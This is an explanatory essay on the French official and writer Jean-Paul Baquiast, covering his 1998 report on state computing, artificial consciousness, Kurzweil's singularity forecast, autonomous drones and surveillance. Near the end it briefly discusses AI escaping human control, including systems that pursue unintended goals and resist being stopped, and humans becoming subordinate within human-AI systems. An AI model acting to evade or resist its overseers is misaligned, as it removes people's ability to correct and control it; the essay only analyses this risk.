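# Jean-Paul Baquiast and "Automates intelligents": writings on AI, transhumanism and the singularity

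## Who is Jean-Paul Baquiast, and what was "Automates intelligents"?

Jean-Paul Baquiast is a French former senior civil servant who, from around 2000, ran "Automates intelligents" ("Intelligent automata"), a website and review on artificial intelligence and robots. He has also written books on materialism and the future of humanity. His official work dealt with a drier subject, the computers of the French state, and he had been at it for more than thirty years before the review existed. (The historian Paul Baquiast is someone else.)

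The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines surpass human intelligence and keep improving themselves in ways people cannot predict or control. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to extend their abilities and lifespans far beyond present limits. Posthumanism is a family of views on what succeeds or displaces the human being as the centre of thought and history. Artificial consciousness is consciousness, or a working equivalent, that engineers build into a machine.

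### An official among the first computers

The political scientist Pierre-Yves Baudot, who has studied how computers entered the French prefectures and the Interior Ministry between 1966 and 1975, outlines Baquiast's early career in a footnote to *La compatibilité des systèmes*. Baquiast earned a diploma from Sciences Po in Paris with a thesis on the US Department of Agriculture, and from 1960 to 1962 he attended ENA, the school that trained France's top administrators. In 1962 he was a *contrôleur d'État* at the Finance Ministry, an official who monitors the finances of public bodies. In 1966 he became deputy for administrative questions at the Délégation à l'informatique, the government's new office for computing policy.

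At that time, savings seemed to require large computing centres with powerful machines and highly qualified staff. This meant deciding where to put the computer and, more delicately, who could query it. According to Baudot, the Interior Ministry's computing commission did its best to avoid both decisions. Robert Galley, who headed the Délégation, promised in 1967 that computing would bring life to regional bodies. Baquiast was less sure, and told a committee in April 1969 that computing would probably tend to concentrate if the administration used peripherals (terminals connected to a distant computer) to make its dealings with individuals easier. Baudot presents the two remarks as the opposing logics of the whole period. Local authorities had reason to worry. Yves Boucly, an inspector general at the Interior Ministry, wrote of "pumping stations", which Baudot takes to mean towns that supplied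 data for the centre to interpret.

Baquiast's remark is one sentence from the minutes of a meeting, which is too little to infer a philosophy from. But in the 1990s he returned to the worry behind it, that the layout of a technical system can determine who holds power around it.

In *Les inforoutes et les administrations publiques*, a seven-page article for a journal issue comparing France and Québec, Baquiast (1997) argued that "information superhighways" would redefine the relations between the administration, businesses and citizens. He expected this to affect how people express their needs as much as how the state finds the means to meet them. In training, for example, he thought networks would force a new division of roles in advising people, drawing up programmes and teaching, though the change would show only in those parts of society already moving that way.

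The subtitle describes a "systemic or organicist" approach. A systemic approach treats institutions as parts of a whole, so that a change in one part alters the others. An organicist approach also likens that whole to a living body. The abstract fits the systemic description well enough, but it contains no biology, and the English title omits "organicist". The word is therefore weak evidence that Baquiast already held a biological theory of institutions in 1997.

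### The report to Émile Zuccarelli

Baquiast set out his thinking from these years most fully in *Rapport sur l'impact des nouvelles technologies de l'information et de la communication*, a June 1998 report to Émile Zuccarelli, the minister for the civil service, state reform and decentralisation. The government had just adopted a programme to bring France into the "information society", and Baquiast asked whether its measures could work unless officials and citizens changed their idea of what an administration is. People he met while preparing the report told him that it would be barely read and forgotten on publication, like all the others on the Internet from the past three years.

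He had high hopes for the Internet. He wrote that every problem has a solution called communication and working together, and that once those words are replaced with "Internet", it only remains to find the solution. Taken literally, this is absurd, and he admits that a similar postulate further on is deliberately a little idealistic. But this belief explains why a report on office equipment turns so quickly to the future of the state.

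Baquiast bases the analysis on what he calls convergence, in which old borders fall and things that were once separate meet, overlap and clash. Networks converge in a technical sense, because once signals are digital, a cable, a radio link or a satellite can each carry voice, data and pictures. He expected this everywhere in the developed world within three years, and in much of the poorer world within three to five, at about the same cost to users as television.

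Connected officials then find themselves working with new partners, which is the convergence of actors. These partners include their counterparts in other European countries, town halls, small firms, associations and individual volunteers. Baquiast thought that legal borders would have to give way to the need to cooperate. He saw a danger in this, because territories differ in wealth and inequality between them arises on its own. A state that wants equal public services would therefore have to work harder for them than before.

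The cultures of the civil service and of people who work in networks also converge, though less comfortably. The civil service brings legality, hierarchy, integrity and equal treatment. Baquiast respected these values but thought they had become rigid, leaving departments closed off and hoarding information. People who work in networks bring sharing, initiative, mobility and a blurred line between work and creative leisure. Baquiast wanted a new social contract between the state, its citizens and its own staff. He thought it an illusion to rely on authority, so he wanted to reach this contract through negotiation, with volunteers and time to adapt.

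Baquiast's best example illustrates the convergence of timescales. An administration reorganises its services, with difficulty and after long delays, to meet a public demand. By the time the new structure is in place, the Internet has made it obsolete, and the offices just abolished look useful again. He argued that deciding, acting, evaluating and correcting now overlap, and that an administration that still does them one after another will discredit itself.

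Some of his contemporaries feared that "convergence" would end the nation state. Jack Lang, the Socialist politician, had spoken of an ultraliberal Trojan horse in Brussels. Baquiast called the risk certain and the offensive by large international groups obvious. He also pointed to organised crime, which had learned to use the globalised economy faster than the police had. He argued that no society, national or global, can do without public power, but that the state must stop protecting every kind of conservatism.

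### Europe, money and the people at the bottom

Baquiast expected public power to become European, with each member state's administration becoming a regional one inside a federal whole. He saw France as standing "at the dawn of the construction of the United States of Europe". Nearly three decades later, the Union is still not a federation, and national civil services have not become its regional branches.

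His account of how it might come about holds up better. The treaties blocked joint administration, because the principle of subsidiarity reserves many powers to the member states, and he knew of only one programme, IDA, with a legal basis for shared applications. He proposed to get around this with small demonstrations. He thought an Internet service showing pollution in the Rhine basin would mean more to people than the abstract projects Brussels was financing, and that its users might see what they were missing and start to demand common institutions. In his view, a social, administrative and political Europe would come only if citizens felt the need for it and campaigned.

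He also wanted French ministries to sit in the bodies that settle Internet names and standards rather than delegate this to a technical agency, since the decisions would bind the ministries themselves. He thought the state should keep proprietary software but encourage free software (which anyone may use and modify) wherever it brought an advantage, so that the state would not depend entirely on its suppliers. He warned French firms that foreign competitors were eavesdropping on the networks. These positions are close to what people now call technological sovereignty, the ability of a state or of Europe to develop and control the technologies it depends on.

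The cost of equipment and training, excluding schools, came to at least 1 to 3 billion francs a year (very roughly 150 to 460 million euros) for two or three years. Baquiast remarks that it would have been politically correct not to mention this. The poorer services had hardly more than one modern computer for every ten to fifteen staff, usually without an Internet connection, though he concedes that nobody had exact figures.

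He estimates that equipping a hundred people from scratch would cost 1.8 to 2 million francs, but the items in his footnote (15,000 francs per person for hardware and cabling, 10,000 for software, then a server and security) add up to almost 2.7 million. The total would match his estimate if software cost 1,000 francs per person, so the 10,000 probably has an extra zero.

Baquiast wanted each purchase made with this money to follow from a project that an office had thought up itself. He did not want the state to hand out machines, as France had done in the 1980s with the *Plan informatique pour tous*, a school computer programme whose errors he cited as something to avoid. He saw the Internet as different from a computer that applies an instruction to calculate a tax bill, because officials could use it to find out whether someone else had already solved their problem, or had the same need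 and would like to work on it together. He wrote that any of the traditional commissions, if asked what to do with the Internet, would reply as it always did: regulate, coordinate, reform, prevent.

So officials and citizens were to invent the uses, while the central administrations encouraged and supported them. A local office with no equipment could start by answering a few e-mails from a single connected computer, and the central administrations would step in once the service had to grow. Projects should stay small, limited to perhaps 2 million francs and eighteen months. This would certainly bring disorder and conflict, "in short, creativity", which would bother only bureaucrats.

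This is in obvious tension with the same report's heavy reliance on direction from the top. Baquiast expects slow and uncertain progress unless ministers give the orders and use the tools themselves, and he wants the prime minister to repeat the message at every interministerial committee. He also sets out a fairly conventional timetable: two to six months to write common specifications for e-mail, directories and electronic signatures, a trial with several hundred workstations lasting a year to eighteen months, and national coverage by 2001 or 2002. The two positions can be reconciled if central government supplies money, standards and a good example and lets others decide on the uses. He hardly discusses whether a ministry that pays for the machines would really leave those decisions to others, beyond asking ministers to trust their subordinates and noting that strong ministerial egos get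 in the way.

Baquiast was optimistic about jobs. He accepted that data-entry workshops and traditional bookkeeping would disappear, but argued that the Internet "does not abolish jobs, it creates them", because there is no limit to the need for people who can work on information and talk to the public. His evidence was that the few connected services already lacked the staff to answer their e-mail properly, which is not enough to support a forecast for the whole civil service. He was more cautious about working conditions. He said that networks must not look like tools for monitoring staff, and he wanted users and union representatives to evaluate the new tools from the first day.

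### The review and the books

The argument of the 1998 report does not involve artificial intelligence. Less than five years later, in January 2003, the French association for artificial intelligence, AFIA (2003), listed Baquiast among the thirteen members of its committee, under the presidency of Marc Schoenauer of INRIA, the national institute for computer science. Christophe Jacquemin and the computer scientist Alain Cardon were also members. Baquiast was an administrator rather than a researcher, but his seat on the committee does mean that researchers knew him.

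According to the association's bulletin for that month, its members' activities included a working group on fault diagnosis in industrial systems, a home automation laboratory in Québec, and publicly funded software projects. Cardon had a more ambitious goal. His 2003 book, *Modéliser et concevoir une machine pensante* ("Modelling and designing a thinking machine"), refers in its subtitle to a "constructible approach" to artificial consciousness. It came out in Paris under the imprint "Automates intelligents", so the review also issued books.

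The subject was a bold choice. Sabah (2022), in *Conscience et Intelligence artificielle(s) vues par Jacques Pitrat*, an article on a French AI pioneer that cites Cardon's book, writes that AI researchers avoided consciousness for many years because they found the notion too vague for science. Sabah credits the revival of interest to Darwinian evolution and to materialism, the view that physical laws must also account for feelings, consciousness and free will. By publishing Cardon, the imprint took a side in that revival. The book also fits the subjects of Baquiast's own books, though one title is not enough to establish an editorial line. The review's exact founding date, Jacquemin's part in it, the size of its readership and whether it still appears remain uncertain.

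Baquiast, a materialist, set out most of his own thinking in three books. The earlier two are *Pour un principe matérialiste fort* ("For a strong materialist principle") and *Le paradoxe du sapiens* ("The paradox of sapiens"). The third, *Ce monde qui vient* ("This world that is coming"), from the Paris publisher L'Harmattan (Baquiast, 2015), is about the future, and its subtitle names the sciences, materialism and posthumanism.

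## How does Baquiast explain minds, machines and the growth of technology?

Baquiast's exact definition of the strong materialist principle is uncertain, as is the meaning of the paradox in the title of *Le paradoxe du sapiens*. *Sciences et technologies* (Baquiast, 2015), a short essay for a journal of political psychology, mentions neither, but it does give his views on how machines might become conscious and how humans evolve together with their tools.

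Any thoroughgoing materialism denies that the mind contains a soul or some other ingredient outside physics. It is tempting to go straight from there to thinking machines. Written out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A human mind is the work of a physical system, the brain and the rest of the body.
2. What makes this system a mind is how its parts are organised, whatever they are made of.
3. A machine could have the same organisation.
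4. Therefore a machine could have a mind.

Materialism is only the first premise, because materialists can still disagree about whether organisation is enough for consciousness. Digestion is a physical process, but as the philosopher John Searle liked to point out, a computer model of a stomach digests nothing. Consciousness might likewise depend on living tissue, or on a body that has to feed itself and can die. Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI from the 1960s on, argued that people make sense of the world through their bodily involvement in it. Alternatively, consciousness might be like arithmetic, which gives the same result on paper, in a head or in a calculator.

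Baquiast defines the "sciences and technologies of the artificial" as those that aim to augment, and then to replace, "the living, the human, the conscious". This definition assumes that technology can at least try to replace consciousness, and he does not argue for that assumption in the essay.

### Robots with a culture of their own

Baquiast expects artificial consciousness to emerge in groups of robots. He writes that researchers have already got swarms of robots to develop symbolic behaviour and social languages that no human imposed on them, much as the first humans did. He thinks that once people give such robots real independence, they will develop forms of thought and even consciousness. The robots would organise these into cultures that perform as well as human ones and are probably more original. He thinks this would be especially valuable in space, where robots would have to understand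 their surroundings far from any control centre.

Baquiast names no experiment. If robots settle on shared signals that no designer chose, this shows that a group can produce a convention, but it isn't evidence that the robots experience anything. The comparison with early humans does not help much either. Our ancestors were presumably conscious before they could talk, so language is unlikely to be the source of their consciousness.

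The robots have bodies that move, sense things and run into obstacles, which partly answers the worry that a program on a server has no involvement in the world. But they are still not alive, and if consciousness requires life, adding sensors will not make them conscious.

Baquiast also describes a more direct approach, modelling the human brain. Researchers observe patients, take brain images and study nervous tissue under the microscope, then use what they learn to build artificial brains from software and suitable hardware. He cites two large programmes, the European Human Brain Project and the American BRAIN initiative, and calls the task potentially immense. The approach depends heavily on the premise that organisation is enough, so that a sufficiently good copy of a brain would be a mind. If that premise is false, the copy would be like the model stomach. Baquiast does not discuss which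 outcome to expect.

### Alain Cardon's thinking machine

Alain Cardon had a much more detailed proposal. The review's imprint published his 2003 book and published him again in 2011. Baquiast's reasons for supporting him are uncertain. Both men look for consciousness in what many interacting parts do together. They had also sat on the same committee of the French AI association, and knowing each other may have mattered as much as their shared idea.

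Cardon (2018), in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, restated the project. He describes AI as software that simulates human reasoning within particular fields of knowledge, a description that doesn't fit later general-purpose language models. He wants instead to build a machine with intentional thoughts, desires and needs. He first models the human mind, then transfers the model to software. The French edition, *Au-delà de l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), calls this a "transposition" of the human psychic system. The English translation calls it "substituting the human psyche", which makes the plan sound more alarming than it is.

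The model starts from Freud's division of the mind into unconscious, preconscious and conscious parts, and Cardon adds an "organisational layer" that binds them together. He also wants to combine two ways of building a mind. An engineer working from the bottom up connects many small elements and asks how they come to represent anything. One working from the top down starts with an ordered inventory of concepts and asks how a system could move around in it. To combine the two, Cardon would use the same kind of element for small details and broad ideas, and have these elements control themselves.

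The elements of the software are agents, small programs that each act independently within limits and have information about only part of the overall task. In a multi-agent system, many agents run at once without a central program controlling them, and the system's overall behavior results from their interactions.

Cardon explains the process mainly in terms of the brain. The system adapts information from the senses, so in a sense it constructs its own inputs. Groups of neurons then become active, each carrying some feature of the object. When someone hears a dog behind a gate, for example, one group might carry the bark, another the word "dog", and another the memory of a bite (the example is not Cardon's). The groups activate each other and join into larger groups, and elements Cardon calls regulators influence how they combine. Every exchange alters both the sender and the receiver, a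 property he calls co-activity.

For an instant the whole settles into a stable form, which is the thought. The system feels this thought, stores it and uses it to build the next one. Cardon insists that the system stores the shape of the pattern, not a set of parts. Remembering the dog therefore means rebuilding something like the earlier pattern rather than looking up an entry in a dictionary.

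Cardon explains intention through what he calls the aim. He writes that a conscious event does not happen by chance and must have a target that is more or less settled beforehand. Some thoughts pass almost at once, while others last because the system is concentrating on a subject. The computer version handles this with regulation agents, an organisational memory, artificial emotional states, "tendencies" and an algorithm that produces a series of representations around a chosen theme. An intention would then be a lasting influence on what the agents build next. Cardon even plans for such systems to have a feeling of existing and for two of them to form a "momentary symbiosis".

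Baquiast describes the mind as a system that constantly reorganises itself and never returns to a fixed starting point. He expects some readers to object that the word "system" turns the mind into a mere mechanism. He replies that he doesn't mean a conventional program, which passes through states that someone defined in advance, and he agrees that describing thought that way would be "reductive and even absurd".

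Constant reorganisation distinguishes such a system from clockwork, but it doesn't show that the system has a mind. A thunderstorm also reorganises itself constantly, and nobody thinks it has one. The main difficulty is that Cardon defines thinking as the production of "felt" representations, so a program that builds all the right patterns is thinking only if it also feels them. He describes this feeling as the system's own evaluation of a pattern while building it. An engineer could program an evaluation, but whether the program would experience anything while evaluating is in dispute, and Cardon assumes in his definition that it would.

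Critics of artificial consciousness have long made a broader version of this complaint. *Conscience militaire artificielle et monde militaire*, a text on the French army's website, quotes a remark that a system may simulate all the functions of a human being without being a human person. The remark is not about Cardon, and his argument doesn't require a human person, since a cat is presumably conscious without being one. The objection would be stronger against him if it said that a system may simulate all those functions without feeling anything.

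A working machine would not settle the matter, but it would give the two sides something to examine. Cardon's case consists of definitions, hypotheses, an architecture and an algorithm, and it is uncertain whether anyone has ever run the complete design. Yet he writes confidently that computers "can be equipped with a psyche similar to the human psyche", as though people only had to decide to do it. He does take that decision seriously, writing in the French introduction that anyone who develops such systems must either choose how they will be used or justify a decision not to build them.

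### Humans and their tools as one unit

Baquiast's most distinctive idea concerns technology in general, not only conscious machines. At the end of the essay, he argues that humans have developed in symbiosis with their technologies ever since some australopithecines (early African relatives of modern humans) used the first tools. He thinks people overlook this when they claim, as they often do, that the systems humans have helped to create will soon surpass them. He calls the mixed entities that result from this symbiosis anthropotechnical systems. Human and technological determinisms evolve in parallel inside each one, and Darwinian competition between these systems shapes the Earth, "for the better as for the worse".

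He explains this in only a few lines and leaves out most of the mechanism. The unit is a group of humans together with the technologies they use as instruments, but he gives no rule for where one unit ends and the next begins. A toolmaker holding a stone could count, and so could a company or a country. He does not specify what varies between units, though the essay mentions many candidates, from software to prostheses, and he does not discuss inheritance. What brings success is easier to infer, because he predicts that robots will appear wherever someone judges that they will bring profits and power that can't be gained by other means.

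His account of "digitised humans" is a good test case, although he does not call it "anthropotechnical" himself. When people use telephones and the Internet, they leave traces such as their messages, their locations and data from the objects they own. Organisations collect many of these traces without asking, and people hand over others freely, hoping to get noticed. Storing and analysing the data is expensive, so in 2015 only intelligence agencies and a few big web companies, most of them American, did it. Their software picks out interesting individuals or predicts how groups will behave. Over time it also begins to make decisions that people had thought were reserved for humans, as already happened in high-frequency trading.

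Baquiast leaves out the step in which better software attracts more users, who leave more traces, which improve the software. Users, engineers, servers and programs then grow together as a single system that nobody designed as a whole. He calls the companies in the middle of it "smiling predators" and reports that many observers speak of a digital gulag.

An individual has little power to steer such a system. People can stop posting, but that doesn't prevent others from collecting data about them without asking. Baquiast thinks the values of traditional humanism have little influence over technologies that multiply and accelerate in this way. His determinism has gaps, though, because his account still depends on people's choices. He expects ethical concerns to make researchers cautious about altering the human genome, at least at first, and his robot populations become independent only after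 someone has authorised it. He attributes the difference between genetics and the artificial to how fast the artificial spreads, which is plausible for software but less so for robots, since someone has to pay for each one.

### Is the competition really Darwinian?

The safest part of the theory is that humans and tools have shaped each other. Dubois (2020), in *Technique et néoténie*, puts this idea in more definite biological terms than Baquiast does. Neoteny is the persistence of juvenile traits into adult life, and Dubois argues that the use of techniques started a process of neoteny that led towards human beings and then continued through four further phases. The anthropologist Georges Guille-Escuret and Dubois (2021) treat agriculture as a product of human ecology, in which technique is a third party that scholars have mostly neglected. On this view, technique can influence people deeply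 and still remain distinct from them.

"Darwinian competition" is a much stronger claim. Natural selection can act on a kind of thing only if its members vary, their offspring resemble them, and their differences cause some to have more offspring than others. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026) applies these conditions to humans and AI in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He does not discuss Baquiast, but he asks what it would take for people and their machines to become a single evolving individual, which is close to the question Baquiast skips.

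Such mergers have happened before. Genes joined into chromosomes, and single cells joined into many-celled bodies. Rainey is interested in cases where the new part comes from inside the lineage, as AI comes from humans. Usually the new part changes how the lineage evolves but leaves the unit of selection as it was. He puts duplicated genes, tools and language in this class. Occasionally the new part becomes an evolving lineage of its own, as have some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that pass from animal to animal. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited a simple group could end up propagating it, rather like a germ line. The outcome depends on whether the old and new parts come to reproduce together.

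By this standard, Baquiast's australopithecine with a stone tool fails. The toolmaker has children, who may learn to make tools, but the toolmaker and tool do not reproduce as a unit. The web companies come closer because they differ and compete, but they also fail because businesses, as Rainey observes, "do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense". A company can succeed by growing until it dominates a market without leaving any descendants.

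Current AI systems do not fill the gap, because they persist and improve without having offspring. Their developers retrain them and keep whatever works. Rainey compares this to Lamarckian inheritance, in which organisms pass on traits acquired during life. Such systems can change the conditions in which humans evolve. If institutions allowed people to have children only when paired with a particular AI, human reproduction would depend on the machine, but only the humans would be reproducing.

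Rainey sees two ways that humans and AI could become an anthropotechnical system in the full Darwinian sense. AI systems might reproduce and evolve by themselves, then form a lasting partnership with humans, as separate organisms do in a symbiosis. Or each child might receive an AI derived from the ones its parents used, so that the pair of human and AI would have a family tree. Rainey imagines that businesses could evolve in a similar way. If a portable AI contained a firm's routines, knowledge and ways of deciding, someone could copy it to a new place, where it would recruit staff and produce a daughter firm much like the parent. Market competition could then act as natural selection on firms, which would make them anthropotechnical systems in the same Darwinian sense. Rainey acknowledges how speculative this is.

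Baquiast's account is easier to defend on a more modest reading, in which designs and practices evolve rather than the mixed entities of humans and machines that use them. Rainey accepts that many technologies evolve in a way that resembles Darwinian evolution, because they vary, people adopt some more than others, and users pass them on by teaching and imitation. A good search engine design can spread this way without any company reproducing. Baquiast's phrase about two sets of determinisms evolving "in parallel" fits this reading better than his talk of competing entities does.

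Baquiast does not promise that social evolution will bring improvement, and his theory gives him no reason to, since competition favours whatever spreads. He thus avoids a common fault of biological theories of society. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, for example, treated social evolution as an advance towards a higher condition.

But if the theory is right, it undermines his use of it. He uses symbiosis to answer people who fear that machines will surpass humans, but the partners in a symbiosis are unequal. Mitochondria, which supply complex cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria that lost most of their genes and came under the control of the cell's nucleus. Rainey warns that humans could likewise become essential but subordinate parts of a human–AI individual, and that having created the AI would not protect them.

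## What does Baquiast expect from superintelligent machines, and who should control them?

The best-known forecast that machines will surpass humans comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later joined Google. In *Des ordinateurs intelligents...et conscients*, Blanc reviewed one of Kurzweil's early books, which made forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil argued there that computers would become intelligent and even conscious, and would compete directly with people. They would also let people "remake" themselves, if not become immortal. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity in 2045.

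Le Monde's *Vivre avec les robots, entre mythe et réalité* opens with Kurzweil's prediction that in 2045, AI will be a billion times more powerful than all human brains combined. He based the date on the price of computing. He estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that a thousand dollars would buy this much computing power by around 2020. With the population rounded up to ten billion, all human brains together do about 10²⁶, which he expected a thousand dollars to buy by the mid-2040s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, it gets a billion machines, each with as much computing power as all human brains combined.

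Getting from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁶ in twenty-five years takes about thirty-three doublings, or one every nine months. At the pace of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, this would take sixty-six years. Kurzweil's timeline therefore requires the growth rate to increase, and he argues that it does, because engineers use each generation of technology to build the next.

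Because fast hardware alone doesn't make a mind, Kurzweil also expects scientists to scan the brain closely enough to copy its methods into software. He predicts that machines that match people will then design better machines, starting a runaway cycle of improvement. He expects people to connect their brains to these machines and improve with them. Opinions Libres' French account, *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité*, is less optimistic and says that machines might overtake humans if humans fail to control them.

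### How much of this Baquiast accepts

In his essay of January 2015, Baquiast mentions neither Kurzweil nor the singularity. He does take a position on most of the steps, though.

Baquiast accepts the acceleration and shares Kurzweil's expectation that the growth will become exponential, but he doesn't include the curves, prices or doubling times that Kurzweil gives.

Baquiast writes that many specialists think a humanoid robot with an artificial brain and all the information on the Internet could appear within twenty to thirty years. Counted from 2015, that means 2035 to 2045, which is close to Kurzweil's forecast. Baquiast names none of the specialists and does not quite adopt their estimate, but he evidently takes it seriously, because he thinks partial artificial brains will probably spread before then, some to explore "strategic fields" and some to boost the brains of volunteers.

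Baquiast thinks machines already outperform humans on particular tasks. He describes robots that adapt and make decisions beyond human competence, with reaction times that conventional machines and controls can't match. His robots become independent and develop cultures, but he never describes them repeatedly designing better versions of themselves, the runaway process that defines Kurzweil's singularity.

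Baquiast objects to the conclusion that machines will soon surpass humans, arguing that humans and technologies evolve together. This objection works against people who picture machines as a rival species, but not against Kurzweil, who also expects humans and machines to merge. They differ more over what happens after the merger. Kurzweil describes a single civilisation growing more intelligent, while Baquiast describes many combinations of people and machines competing with each other.

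It is uncertain whether Baquiast changed his mind about any of this before or after January 2015, or what he argues about AI in *Ce monde qui vient*, his 2015 book on posthumanism.

### Better bodies for those who can pay

According to Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), transhumanists hope for stronger bodies and minds, new faculties, and an end to infirmity, ageing and perhaps death. People changed this much would count as posthumans.

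Baquiast expects engineers to redesign microbes, plants, farm animals and humans. He writes that within half a century people will have altered many of the species they live with, and will keep the "historical" ones only as a record. He expects them to alter the human genome too, marginally at first and then more systematically, to cure disease or improve their descendants. He thinks the gains in health, performance and lifespan will be large enough for most people to accept the changes or even seek them out. This would open the way to research leading to post-humans. He attributes researchers' initial caution to "so-called ethical reasons", which suggests he has little respect for those reasons.

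Machines offer a second route. Prostheses already make up for disabilities, and Baquiast expects them to become more autonomous and to move from the limbs and senses to the internal organs and then the brain. Some would require surgery, and others would let people operate devices remotely by speaking or just by thinking. He also expects engineers to alter the abilities of animals that could usefully work alongside humans.

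Baquiast expects that as prostheses begin to outperform ordinary bodies, healthy people will want them too, provided they have "sufficient resources". He says nothing more about who gains and does not ask what happens to everyone else, although his theory gives him reason to. If groups of people and their technologies compete, a group that can afford better brains has an advantage and can use the proceeds to buy the next improvement. People who don't want an implant might then have to accept one or lose their jobs.

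Almost everything in these passages is a prediction. Baquiast calls the gains from genetic modification "advantages", which shows some approval, but he doesn't urge anyone to pursue them or propose that the state pay for them. The essay doesn't provide enough evidence to call him a transhumanist.

*Transhumanisme*, published in CNRS Le Journal, the magazine of France's national research agency, argues more explicitly that people should not reject brain implants, gene therapy or bionic limbs out of hand, but should watch how others use them. It also notes that Google, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon had started trying to define good practice, including ethics. Baquiast distrusts some of these companies, but he discusses them in connection with surveillance and never considers that they might also sell the implants.

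### What the French critics object to

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia is the best-known French critic of the singularity. In *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017), he considers whether people should fear AI. The publisher's summary describes Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as "techno-gurus" and belief in the singularity as a "new millenarianism", a modern version of the old expectation that the present world will soon end and a transformed one will begin.

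The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil, who offers a date and a hope of escaping death. But it describes the believers, and a forecast that sounds like a prophecy can still come true. AI has advanced so quickly since 2017 that the resemblance is no longer much of a reason to dismiss forecasts of very powerful machines. The comparison fits Baquiast poorly, at least on AI, because he describes no single moment after which everything is different.

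Leroux and Larivée (2025), in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*, object to the reasoning instead. They argue from the basic principles of scientific work that the case for the singularity only looks scientific. They say its supporters use scientific language to make claims about the future seem true, as in pseudoscience.

This does apply to Baquiast, most of all when he writes about space. He writes that humanity will inevitably have to take refuge somewhere other than Earth if a cosmic catastrophe strikes. He says relativity forbids craft from Earth to travel fast enough to reach even a nearby star such as Proxima Centauri, but that a future theory joining relativity to quantum physics might remove some of the obstacles. He is wrong about relativity, which only rules out travelling faster than light. A craft at a tenth of that speed would reach Proxima in a little over forty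 years. The obstacles are energy and engineering, and a new theory of gravity may not help with either. Baquiast admits that the subject borders on science fiction, but predicts that researchers will certainly not lack money for it, because it is so motivating.

Baquiast's predictions are also harder to disprove than Kurzweil's, which will be wrong if the singularity has not happened by the end of 2045. Baquiast writes that technologies will become autonomous "fairly quickly" and that software will take over decisions "progressively", and these predictions have no deadline.

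Other objections are more damaging to Kurzweil. Transistors can't shrink forever, and a past exponential trend may not continue. If computing had improved only at the pace of Moore's law from 2020 on, his own arithmetic would give a date in the mid-2080s instead of the mid-2040s. That delay would barely affect Baquiast's forecast, since he expects robots to spread wherever someone finds them profitable, and a robot can be profitable long before it equals all of humanity.

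Both men expected general-purpose AI to come from copying the brain, but it arrived by a different route. The European Human Brain Project, one of the two programmes Baquiast cites, ended in 2023 without a working copy of a human brain. Developers instead trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the Internet, and needed neither a faithful copy of the brain nor a humanoid body. Andler and Khamassi (2026), in *IA, quo vadis ?*, compare AI's sudden arrival in public awareness to a summer storm, though one with a long theoretical and technical history behind it. The Internet's "informational riches", which Baquiast had mentioned almost in passing, mattered most of the ingredients in the 2015 forecast.

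### Drones, cameras and American power

Baquiast writes that drones can already, in theory, identify targets and decide to destroy them on their own, and that developers are giving land and sea vehicles similar abilities. He describes this in a flat tone, adding in the next sentence that surgery is going the same way. He does not call for a ban or a rule that a human must approve each strike.

Baquiast also discusses armed robots separately from conscious ones, which he imagines exploring other planets. By contrast, de Boisboissel's *Conscience artificielle et monde militaire*, which comes from the French army's own research but does not represent its official position, considers whether engineers could make autonomous battlefield machines conscious. Baquiast does not address whether a conscious weapon with a culture of its own would continue to take orders.

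He is much angrier about surveillance. Besides the web companies and their "digital gulag", he names the American National Security Agency, whose activities Edward Snowden had exposed in 2013. He argues that software takes over decisions in this field because networks of cameras produce more footage than any staff could watch, so software has to sort it. Once only the software has processed all of it, people can easily end up letting it decide what to do. Baquiast thinks this has probably happened already in parts of defence and security, and he expects medicine to follow.

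Baquiast returns to the United States in the passage on space, where he treats the American idea of "full spatial dominance" as the highest stage of a will to dominate the world. (The Pentagon's phrase was "full-spectrum dominance", which also covers land, sea, air and information.) Others in France shared his suspicion of American technology. As Nocetti (2021) recounts, a French Senate report warned in March 2013, three months before Snowden's revelations, that Europe might become a "digital colony". Nocetti also lists European weaknesses, including a fragmented market, too little money for start-ups and disagreement between governments. Baquiast's essay describes the powers that prey on Europe but doesn't discuss the weaknesses that made it vulnerable to them.

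### Losing control, or losing it to someone

Baquiast foresees a possible loss of human control. He writes that technologies of the artificial will become autonomous fairly quickly, "échappant éventuellement aux contrôles politiques classiques" ("possibly escaping traditional political controls").

In Baquiast's essay, humans lose control of AI through a series of their own decisions, each made for profit, power or convenience, while governments fall behind. His robots gain their independence because somebody grants it. People who worry about AI escaping human control often have in mind a system that pursues a goal its makers didn't intend and resists their attempts to stop it. No such system appears in the essay, and Baquiast doesn't discuss what goals a machine might have or whether anyone could switch it off.

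Baquiast uses his strongest language for the machines' owners. He describes the companies as predators and says the United States wants to dominate the world, while he finds the machines themselves interesting and, in space, even "precious". He seems to have worried mainly about who holds the technology, but that fear is connected to the fear of losing control to machines. An intelligence agency that lets software choose its suspects gains power over everyone else but gives up some control over its own decisions.

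By 2026 armed forces were using an ability that Baquiast had described as theoretical. Perrot (2026) writes that lethal autonomy no longer seems off limits. Humans still often program a drone's actions, but drones increasingly fire after automatic image recognition, on land and in the air in Ukraine and at sea in the Strait of Hormuz. Reliable figures are scarce, though Ukraine's defence ministry had reported 22,000 missions by autonomous ground robots. A July 2026 summary from the French Sénat also describes growing AI-based autonomy in drones that armies once used only for surveillance, and lists the sea and land versions Baquiast expected. The ownership Baquiast feared is also evident. Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L'Europe face au tournant de la DefTech*, quote Palmer Luckey, founder of the American defence company Anduril, who wants the United States to become the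 world's armoury instead of its policeman. Buhler (2026) writes in *Échelle, vitesse et dépendance* that the "technological sovereignty package" the European Commission presented in June 2026 exposed a dependence on the United States, in both digital technology and weapons, that Europeans had agreed to and long found painless.

In the 2015 essay, Baquiast proposes no European remedy and mentions Europe only as a sponsor of brain research and an investor in space. His 1998 proposals for free software and a federal Europe would be the obvious candidates, but he made them before he wrote about autonomous machines, and it is uncertain whether he meant them to apply to such machines.

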